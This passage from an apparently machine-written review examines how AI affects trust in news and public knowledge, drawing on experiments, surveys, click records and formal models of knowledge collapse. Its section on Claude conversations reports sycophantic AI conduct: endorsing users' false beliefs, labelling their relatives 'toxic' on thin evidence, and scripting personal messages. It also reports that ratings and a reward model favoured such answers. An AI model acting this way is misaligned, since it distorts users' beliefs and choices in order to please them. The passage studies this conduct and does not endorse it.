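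The AI quiz was very hard. The average score was 28%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The average on the country quiz was 88%. Taking the AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and reduced trust in all six news sources and platforms in the survey, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The drops in trust were small, about 0.05 standard deviations for a typical source and 0.1 for all six combined. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the newspaper fell by 0.02 from about 2.9.

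Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report in a later presentation of the results that daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the country-quiz group over the next three days, but the increase then faded. After five months, about 97% of the tracked subscribers who had taken the AI quiz still subscribed, compared with about 96% of the others. This means almost a third fewer cancellations, but a difference of only about 36 people in a group of 3,000.

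Campante and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction with a model in which readers care about how much more accurate one source is than another. Suppose AI fakes lower a social media feed's accuracy from 70% to 55%, but a good newspaper's only from 95% to 93%, because the newspaper can check what it prints. Readers are right to trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 25 points to 38, so the newspaper is worth more to them.

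The behavior fits this model better than the trust ratings do. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell less than trust in Instagram or the tabloid *Bild*, but by about as much as trust in TikTok, which started at about 0.25 and so had little room to fall. The increase in visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, and light readers didn't change their habits. The AI quiz may also have created some goodwill toward the newspaper for raising the subject, although the newspaper gave the comparison group a quiz too.

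A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting effect on trust or on concern about misinformation. These respondents rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.997 out of 3, so the survey could hardly have detected a gain. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the registration of a larger experiment by Campante and others, describes a test with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. One group received an email with an article that teaches readers to spot fake videos, another received an email with an ordinary article, and a third received no email. This could show whether readers respond the same way when the newspaper offers help along with the warning.

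### When people catch an AI system in an error

In the newspaper experiment, people learned that they could not spot fakes. Someone who catches a chatbot giving a wrong answer learns instead that the chatbot makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues link the distrust of labeled articles to "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this aversion in 2015, when they found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when avoiding it is a mistake. In 2018 they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

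Those algorithms made numerical forecasts. A chatbot's user can object and ask for a correction, which might soften the reaction in the same way but might also make the user wonder what else was wrong.

Losing a lot of trust after one error can be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot's accuracy on medical questions is equally likely to be 95% or 70%. A wrong answer is six times as likely if the accuracy is 70% (30% against 5%), so after seeing one, she should put the chance that it is 95% at one in seven. She should then expect the next answer to be right with a probability of about 74%, down from 82.5%. How much she should also doubt other sources depends on what caused the error. Another chatbot trained on similar text may well share that cause, but the error gives her no reason to trust a newspaper less if it played no part in the answer.

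The labeling experiment is only indirect evidence of whether people draw the line there. The label made readers doubt one article without making them more worried about online news in general. But they had not seen the AI make a mistake, and they answered right after reading one article. An error that costs someone money could cause wider doubt, particularly if the chatbot had attributed the false statement to a real news organization.

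### Cynicism or a shift toward reputable sources

If AI made people generally cynical, they would believe less and also stop looking for better information. The warnings lower belief in true claims, and the newspaper's quiz reduced trust even in a source its readers rated very highly. But these effects are mostly small, and those that researchers followed up had disappeared within a week or a year. Neither the labels nor the politicians' false claims detectably reduced confidence in news as a whole, except when the comparison was with an apology.

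However, showing people a single warning is a weak test of whether warnings make them cynical, because people now see such warnings often. Tulin and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may already have made people suspicious by default. But their comparison group leaned only slightly toward calling news fake, and the lean was too small to distinguish from none.

People who doubt what they see may instead turn to sources with a reputation to protect. The newspaper experiment is good evidence that some do, because it recorded visits and cancellations as well as opinions. It also shows that trust in a newspaper can fall while its use rises, so a survey that finds less trust in newspapers doesn't by itself show that people are abandoning them.

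But nearly all of those readers already paid for a newspaper they trusted, and people without such a source may react differently. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who grow skeptical of mainstream news turn to alternative channels, which may check facts less carefully. The same warning could therefore lead subscribers to return to their newspaper and lead people who already distrust newspapers to avoid them more.

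## Surveys and usage records of reliance and trust

Surveys and usage records cover far more people than experiments do, and in ordinary life, but they rarely show what caused a change. Most experiments on trust last a few minutes, and the largest one followed readers of a single German newspaper. The widest survey of news habits is the Digital News Report from Oxford's Reuters Institute, which questioned almost 100,000 people online for the 2026 edition, about 2,000 in each of 48 countries and territories.

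### Who gets news from chatbots

The share of people who had used a chatbot for news in the past week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Over the same year, the share who say they trust most news most of the time fell from 40% to 37%, the lowest since the institute began asking in 2015. The 10% figure covers only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, not the AI summaries above Google's results. Only 1% call chatbots their main source of news.

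Use is highest in South Korea, at 14%, and lowest in Britain, at 4%. It stayed at 6% in the United States, the trade publication Press Gazette reports. The institute classes 38% of the people who get news this way as "news lovers", who follow the news often and with great interest, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the report's chapter on chatbots, reports that 20% of all respondents, 44% of users and 17% of non-users trust news from chatbots. "Users" must mean people who use chatbots for news, because their 10% share of respondents gives the right average (0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17 = 19.7). Trust evidently makes use more likely, or the other way round, but many people have one without the other. In a group of 100 people, about four use chatbots for news and trust that news, six use them without saying they trust it,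 and 15 trust it but don't use chatbots for news.

Of these users, 33% ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. The chatbot's assessment may help someone who has no better guide. But on Hardwig's and Zagzebski's accounts, deciding which sources to trust is the main thing laypeople can still do for themselves, and these users are handing over some of that too.

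American users don't seem especially naive about news from chatbots. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025, and 75% said they never get news from chatbots, while 16% said they do so rarely, 7% sometimes and 2% often. Of those who get any news this way, 24% find it easy to tell what is true, and about half at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate.

### How regular users decide what to check

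Interviews give some idea of why people keep using a source they know to be fallible. In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used a chatbot at least weekly and followed current events. Interviewers watched them use the chatbot and reviewed some of their past conversations with it. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization*, published in January 2026, describes people who add chatbots to their other sources without replacing those sources.

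Most interviewees were broadly critical of the news media for bias and sensationalism, but forgiving when a chatbot got something wrong. Some worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots less biased than other sources, and many of the Indian interviewees saw them as neutral aggregators.

Interviewees tended to treat a link as assurance that the answer was accurate, and rarely opened it. They checked an answer mainly when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already believed. The second habit misses false answers that fit the user's assumptions, which a chatbot's sycophancy makes more likely. Several interviewees checked by asking another chatbot the same question, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistake.

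CNTI's sample of 53 is too small to establish how common its findings are, and CNTI deliberately avoids giving percentages. No interviewee described inaccurate answers as a deal breaker, but the study recruited only people who used chatbots every week, which excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad answer. The same limits apply to a smaller set of interviews at Northwestern University, described in the Columbia Journalism Review, in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher.

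### "Good enough" answers and familiar names

British publishers have a commercial interest in whether people open the links in AI answers. Their trade body, the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,000 people across the UK. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) relies mainly on what people said they would do after getting an answer. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

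The headline claims more than Ipsos measured. Someone who doesn't click may have judged the answer accurate, or may not care enough about the question to check. Ipsos would have had to show people unreliable answers to find out whether they accept them. A more informative result is that almost 40% of daily AI Mode users finish their search inside it, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Habit might make people less careful, though people who are satisfied with AI answers are also more likely to become daily users.

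The survey also asked how much people trusted the news organization that an answer cited. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that more than 90% of people who completely trusted the organization trusted the answer. The share fell to about 25% among those who neither trusted nor distrusted the organization, and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it.

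This is a correlation, and some of it may come from trusting people who give high marks to everything. An experiment could settle the matter by attaching different names to the same answer at random. If the effect is real, it is sensible only when the answer matches the source, and audits have found that it often doesn't. CNTI noticed the same transfer in its interviews, where a source's credibility rubbed off on the chatbot's answer whether or not the answer was faithful to it. A respected newspaper's name can thus make a garbled version of its reporting more believable. Nor does trust in the name reliably send people to the original, since 32% of those who completely trusted the source said they would stop at the answer. (So did 35% of those who completely distrusted it, presumably for a different reason.)

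### Clicks when a summary appears

Researchers can use browsing records to observe what people do instead of asking them what they would do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes the web histories of 900 US adults who let Pew track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

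Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't, so the summary may not be the whole cause. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches of ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types a short name probably wants to visit a website, while someone who types a full question may want only a fact. Pew also checked which searches produced summaries by rerunning them in April, so some results will have differed from what people saw in March.

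Agarwal and Sen (2026) removed these doubts with an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension and recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. For about a third of the participants, chosen at random, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space, and few of them noticed the change. A control group of about the same size searched Google as usual.

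On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The Overview cut clicks by 38%. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. A June revision of the paper put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. That is fairly close to the difference in Pew's records, where the click rate was 47% lower on pages with a summary.

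People without Overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. Agarwal and Sen infer that the summaries take visitors from publishers without measurably improving search. People who saw the summaries opened fewer pages but didn't feel they were missing anything. The experiment didn't test whether they ended up better or worse informed.

The remaining participants had all their searches redirected to AI Mode. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to avoid the redirection. Many ordinary searchers apparently don't want AI for everything, though people who volunteer for interviews about chatbots may prefer it to a list of links.

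### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest far more clicking than browsing records do, but the figures are calculated on different bases. The Reuters Institute's earlier *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) provides one of these figures, using data from six countries.

| Source | Who or what it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | People who use chatbots for news and say they always or often click through | 42% |
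| Reuters Institute, 2026 | The same answer as a share of all respondents in 27 countries and territories, users or not | 4% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People who had seen AI answers in search and say they always or often click the links | 33% |
| Reeves, 2026 | British ChatGPT users who say they would click at least one media link | 26% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Recorded visits to Google pages with a summary in which the user clicked a link in it | 1% |

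The 42% and the 4% come from the same answers. About 9% of respondents in those 27 places use chatbots for news, and 42% of that group is just under 4% of all respondents. The 42% is the relevant figure for whether chatbot users check their sources, while publishers worried about lost visitors need the 4%. Among users, the share ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The overall 42% is close to the share for search engines (44%) and somewhat higher than that for social media (36%).

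The closest comparison between what people say and what they do is between the 33% who say they "always or often" click links in AI search answers and the 1% of visits in which Pew recorded such a click. The figures needn't be equal, since one counts people and the other counts visits. But if that third of people searched as much as everyone else and clicked only one time in five, clicks would occur in about 7% of visits, seven times what Pew recorded. The two studies covered different countries, and Pew tracked only the first three links in each summary, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. People probably overstate how often they check the links.

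In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who worked on the chatbot chapter, advises caution about such answers because people may not remember what they did and may report what sounds responsible. Pew's records cover only Google, so they can't be used to test the 42% figure for chatbots. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn more about the source, and less likely to say they wanted more detail.

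Stated trust, by contrast, understates how much people rely on AI answers. Only a fifth of people say they trust news from chatbots, but most searches aren't about news. AI summaries also appear in search results without anyone asking for them, and in Pew's records people almost never followed their links. So people can rely on AI answers many times a week without forming any opinion about whether AI deserves trust.

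### Records of conversations

A click record can't show what someone asked a chatbot or how they took the answer. Companies that run chatbots have this information, but when they analyze it they are studying their own products. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use (Chatterji and others, 2025) to support the point that people rely on chatbots for help with decisions at work. Sharma and colleagues' own study, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, looks for conversations in which such reliance could go wrong.

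A study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 defines a person as "disempowered" if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone or losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off if they have GPS.

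A single conversation seldom reveals what a person truly values or does next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They filtered out purely technical conversations and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest for features that could lead to each kind of harm. In Anthropic's example, a user fears a rare disease because of common symptoms. The potential for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share the symptoms and recommends a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

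| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In some cases of distorted value judgment, users asked who was in the right and Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "manipulative", or told users what to put first in a relationship. Where actions were distorted, Claude had usually written a complete script for a personal message. Some users asked what to say over 50 or 100 exchanges and sent Claude's replies nearly word for word.

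These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a week, 1 in 1,300 would be about 77,000 conversations a week. The rates also average over very different subjects. Disempowerment potential appeared in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in almost none about software. Users mostly asked for Claude's judgment without being pushed, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Claude gave it.

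The reliability of the severe rates depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless conversations. It flagged roughly 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 1 in 1,300, for severely distorted beliefs. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, about 300 of those flags would be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000, about 750 would be, which is most of them. The researchers checked the ratings against human labels, but errors this rare would hardly show up in a sample of ordinary conversations, so the flagged conversations are the most important ones to check.

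The classifier also had only the user's account of events. It could detect that Claude had called someone's partner manipulative on thin evidence, but not whether the partner was manipulative. It could also miss a false answer that was plausible and suitably modest in tone. The rates therefore don't estimate how many people came away from Claude with a false belief. Because one Claude model judged the conversations of others, it may also miss some of the same errors they do.

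Some conversations contained signs that harm had occurred. Users who had adopted conspiracy theories wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some seem to have ended relationships or canceled subscriptions as a result. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my intuition". Even in the worst-affected subjects, such signs appeared in well under 1% of conversations. Many people who act on a chatbot's advice won't come back to tell it how things went, whether badly or well.

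The researchers also examined a different set of conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. This fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people preferred the agreeable chatbot that left them less willing to apologize. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment or a script, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings.

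That exception is the most worrying part of the study. People can learn that a message was a mistake when the recipient stops replying, but a false belief feels to them like any other belief. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect some kinds of bad advice, but training on ratings may reward the answers that mislead people most successfully. The study doesn't show how strong this effect would be, and people who rate conversations aren't typical. However, Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

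The rated conversations are also the only evidence of a trend. Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of them had moderate or severe potential, with most of the rise after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. And as models make fewer simple mistakes, users complain about mistakes less, so the remaining feedback is more personal on average even if nothing else has changed.

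### Whether AI use is lowering trust in news

Chatbot use for news rose by three percentage points while trust in news fell by three, but the new users are too few to account for all of the fall. If 40% of them had trusted the news beforehand, the same share as everyone else, and all of those had lost that trust because of a chatbot, overall trust would have fallen by 1.2 points (40% of 3). These users tend to follow the news keenly, so more of them may have trusted it, but even at 60% the fall would have been 1.8 points.

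Changes in trust also don't match chatbot use well over time or across countries. Trust in news held steady at 40% for three years while chatbots spread quickly. In six countries the institute surveyed, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, with no fall in overall trust. In the United States, trust in news then dropped five points to 25%, though chatbot use for news did not rise.

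The Reuters Institute mainly blames the fall in trust in news on a worsening political climate, including divisive elections, politicians' attacks on journalists and declining trust in institutions. It points to the Philippines, Thailand, Peru and Poland, which had some of the biggest falls. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* also names Ireland, which fits that explanation less well. Political turmoil could both lower trust in news and send people to chatbots for explanations, so the two trends could move together without either causing the other. Distrust of news could also come before chatbot use, as it may have for CNTI's interviewees, who complained about the news media and liked chatbots.

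Another of the institute's explanations, in which AI plays a small part, is that people are getting more of their news from sources they trust less. Social media news is trusted by 22% of people and chatbot news by 20%, both below the figure for news in general. If a tenth of all news use moved from sources that 40% of people trust to sources that 20% trust, average trust would fall by two percentage points, even if nobody's opinion of any source changed. Trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news overall. Social media would account for most of such a shift, because 54% of people get news there or from video networks.

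These results don't rule out that AI has reduced trust. The survey's measure of chatbot use excludes search summaries, as well as the effect of seeing fake pictures on social media or hearing that anything might be fake. Worry about false news online rose by four points to 62%, and the institute lists deepfakes and mass-produced AI content among the reasons in Western Europe. In experiments, warnings and quizzes about AI have slightly reduced trust, so an effect of this kind is plausible, but its size can't be estimated from a yearly average.

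Researchers could get better data by following the same people for several years and recording what they use and whom they trust before and after they take up a chatbot. If trust fell among future users before they started using chatbots, that use could not have caused that part of the fall. Researchers could also compare countries where products arrived at different times. By March 2026, Google had introduced AI Overviews in every country in the Reuters survey except France, so researchers could compare the change in French trust with the change in neighboring countries. But because France is the only exception, an election or scandal there could easily obscure any effect of AI Overviews.

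The most convincing test would be a longer version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which an extension hides AI summaries for a year and participants answer questions about trust at the beginning and end. Researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group, roughly ten times as many as Agarwal and Sen had, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in the share who trust the news. They could also quiz participants on current events to learn whether any loss of trust came with a loss of knowledge. The comparison would still not measure effects shared equally by both groups. For example, if publishers lose so many visitors that they cut their reporting, people whose extension hides the summaries will also have less to read.

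## Models of what shared reliance does to public knowledge

Researchers build formal models to study how AI affects a whole society's knowledge, because they can't give chatbots to one country and withhold them from an identical one. In these models, they make assumptions about how people learn and calculate what follows.

### Why a shared error is different

If three independent advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, their majority answer is correct 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three repeat the answer of the same AI model, and it is also right 80% of the time, their majority is correct only 80% of the time. The same is true if only two of them share the model, because their identical votes always outvote the third.

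Sharing a source makes people wrong on the same questions, even though the average person is no worse informed. Suppose 1,000 people each consult an independent adviser who is wrong on one question in five. About 200 people will be wrong on any question. If they all ask the same AI, with the same error rate, the average is still 200, but all 1,000 are wrong on one question in five and nobody is wrong on the rest. With independent advisers, the 800 people who are right can correct the others, but when everyone is wrong in the same way, nobody has a reason to check the answer.

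A shared source can make up for this if it is accurate enough. An AI that is right 90% of the time does slightly better than a majority of three independent advisers, but worse than a majority of five (94.2%).

For people who ask several chatbots, the calculation depends on how often the models get the same questions wrong. Waight and colleagues found traces of Chinese state media in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes shared errors likely but doesn't show how common they are.

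### Cheap answers that leave out the unusual

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) shows how a society's knowledge could narrow even if AI never states anything false. The paper represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn through traditional research, learn through AI, or learn nothing. Traditional research gives them a random point from the whole curve, while AI costs less but gives only points near the middle.

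The 100 most recent points form the public picture of the subject. People see how much each method has been improving that picture and adjust their choices. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes the existing picture is the whole truth.

Peterson measures the distance between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations it is 0.09 if AI costs as much as traditional research, 0.22 if AI is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is 4.4 times 0.09.)

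These results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, it never supplies anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which removes over 40% of the curve. If the cutoff is two standard deviations, which removes about 5%, cheap AI does little harm. Without new generations, the narrowing stops at the AI's cutoff. The damage is also smaller when people quickly notice the value of rare knowledge.

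Real language models do produce familiar answers more often. Peterson asked two older open models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, though about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. But someone who asks a chatbot specifically about sign languages can get an answer, whereas people in Peterson's model cannot ask the AI for rare knowledge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that uniform answers are not a problem in themselves but become one when a few AI systems supply much of what people read and are easier to use than alternatives such as libraries.

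### Advice that replaces learning

In Peterson's model, people still learn something when they use AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers what happens if good advice leads them to learn less. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both, and the effort of learning produces both at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own software, but if she posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, other people benefit too. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she has no solution to post.

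General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. In slightly simplified notation, the public stock X evolves as

1/X_next = 1/(X + E) + D

where E is what people's learning adds in one period and D is how much the world changes. If X is 4, E is 1 and D is 0.05, the right side is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the stock stays at 4. If AI advice leads people to halve their learning, so that E is 0.5, the stock sinks to about 2.9. It may not stop there, because in the full model people get less out of learning about their own case when general knowledge is poor, so they cut their effort again.

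The outcome depends on how sharply people reduce their effort to learn when the return to that effort falls. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return reduces effort by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). Below that value, more accurate AI advice lowers the stock of general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Above it, the stock declines to zero if it falls below a tipping point, or from any starting level if the advice is accurate enough.

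People's welfare in the model therefore rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point, then falls. Acemoglu and his co-authors consider limiting that accuracy, which in practice could mean giving a patient a worse diagnosis than the system can give. Their other remedy, better pooling of what people learn, is easier to accept. It always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely.

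Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. It probably varies a lot, since doctors and engineers must keep learning to meet licensing rules and avoid liability. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for leaving out overlapping generations, in which older people could pass on what they know. The assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge also seems too strong for an individual. A patient can benefit from the right prescription without knowing pharmacology, although somebody has to know it.

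The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and others (2024), which found that questions on the site fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The programmers may have kept reasoning just as hard in private chats. That would be better for their skills than giving up, but other programmers can't search those chats.

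The model also implies that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing to public knowledge, because the AI depends on that knowledge too. There is little sign of this so far, since newer language models have done better on fixed sets of questions, but the decline could take many years to appear.

### Evidence counted twice

A society could also keep plenty of knowledge but become stuck on a mistake. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people estimating some quantity. Each person makes new measurements and consults an AI, which learns from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, though it partly reflects what they told it earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

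Suppose a group has N − 1 people and one AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Each round trip from people to AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 0.9, old evidence falls to about half a percent of its original weight after 50 round trips. If it is 1.1, the weight grows 117-fold over the same 50 trips, and early evidence outweighs anything people discover later. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group never converges on the truth.

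For 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1, which seems easy to meet. But the AI might give each person less weight as the number of users grows. If λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to take the AI's answers at more than face value. The theorem also counts any lasting error as a failure, however small. If many people's early measurements have independent errors, these will mostly cancel out and the group will settle close to the truth, so the serious danger is an early error that most people share.

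Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people discussing four contested topics with an AI "authority" that drew its beliefs from theirs. On every topic, the simulated people converged on an extreme view. This convergence is not very surprising, because they were instructed to trust the authority and received no new evidence.

The evidence from real users is mixed. In records of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations, the researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three new-version releases with enough data. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.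 Less variety in what people ask about doesn't show that they have adopted false beliefs, or even the same beliefs.

Some changes to the loop might prevent lock-in. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that an AI that retrains too quickly on the population's beliefs can't reliably improve what people learn across different social networks, because it mostly takes in beliefs it has just shaped. Slower retraining can help, and so can replacing a single global system with several local or specialized ones. In their model, though, the truth never changes. After the election of a new pope, a real chatbot that retrained slowly would keep naming the old one for longer unless it could look up the change.

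People can also break the loop by checking for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox by Collins and others, in which copying is easy but leaves a population no better off because fewer people study the world directly. Adding an AI that tracks the population's average belief didn't remove the paradox, but letting people learn for themselves after a copied answer failed did.

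### AI text on the web and in training data

These feedback loops matter more if AI writes much of what people and models learn from. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million web pages with two AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has risen by about eight percentage points a year.

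The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones, such as major platforms and institutions. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. So a reader who sticks to prominent sites will encounter less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

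These figures overstate AI's influence by including pages on which AI only polished a person's writing, and understate it by missing pages that a person wrote using ideas from AI. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of what happens when a language model retrieves text it wrote itself, gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. A detector would correctly classify the text as human, even though the AI chose the films.

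Training on AI text can damage a language model. Peterson describes a test in which Shumailov and others trained each generation of a small model on the previous generation's output. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

That experiment is a poor guide to a web on which three-quarters of pages show no AI text. Peterson cites later work by Dohmatob and others (2024) in which adding human data could, under some conditions, preserve the full range of the original. According to Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, research from 2024 and 2025 suggests that AI text can make training more efficient when it supplements human text, for example by rephrasing it, but that text written entirely by models can make the results worse. The 24% figure therefore doesn't mean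 that future models will collapse, but developers do need to keep enough human text in their training data, including text on rare subjects.

### When AI adds knowledge

In Peterson's model, AI passes on only part of what people could learn without it, and in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's main model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. These assumptions no longer hold in every field, since AI systems produced new mathematical proofs in 2026. Kallel and El Louadi give another example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that any biologist can use.

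Total collapse depends on the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge itself. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add a fixed amount in each period, as it might in fields like mathematics where a program can check the results. The stock then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it by discouraging people from learning. In the earlier example, advice cut people's contribution from 1 to 0.5. If AI adds 0.5, the stock stays at 4, and if it adds more, the stock grows. The Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), concludes that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is very strong. AI's contribution to mathematics may already be strong enough to prevent this.

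The narrowing in Peterson's model also weakens if AI supplies rare or new ideas. But an AI system that makes discoveries for researchers may still give millions of other users the same standard answers, so everyday knowledge could narrow while science advances.

The results on shared errors and lock-in apply even when AI does more than repeat existing knowledge. The majority view among the advisers becomes less accurate because their errors coincide, whether the AI's answers are old or new. In Qiu and colleagues' theorem, every participant, including the AI, can gather new evidence, but old evidence still dominates if people and the AI give each other too much weight.

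Errors can also accumulate when an AI produces new findings that few people can check. A proof-checking program can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people must still check that the formal statement means what they think it does. No such program exists for most claims in medicine, history or politics. Suppose 95% of an AI's new findings are true and nobody checks them. If the errors are independent, the ten findings that a conclusion depends on will all be true only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

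Marchal and colleagues warn that human review of AI-produced knowledge could become obsolete. Hila assumed that language models only transmit knowledge that people have already justified, which is no longer always true. But Hila's concern about people accepting answers they don't understand is more serious when nobody has ever understood the finding. Hardwig's chain of reliance would then end with a machine instead of a person who has the evidence.

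People can judge how far to trust a set of findings by checking a sample. If experts checked a random 100 out of 10,000 findings and found five wrong, they could estimate that between 2% and 11% of all the findings were wrong, though not which ones. This works only as long as enough people have the skills to check findings, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, good AI advice reduces the effort people put into learning such skills.
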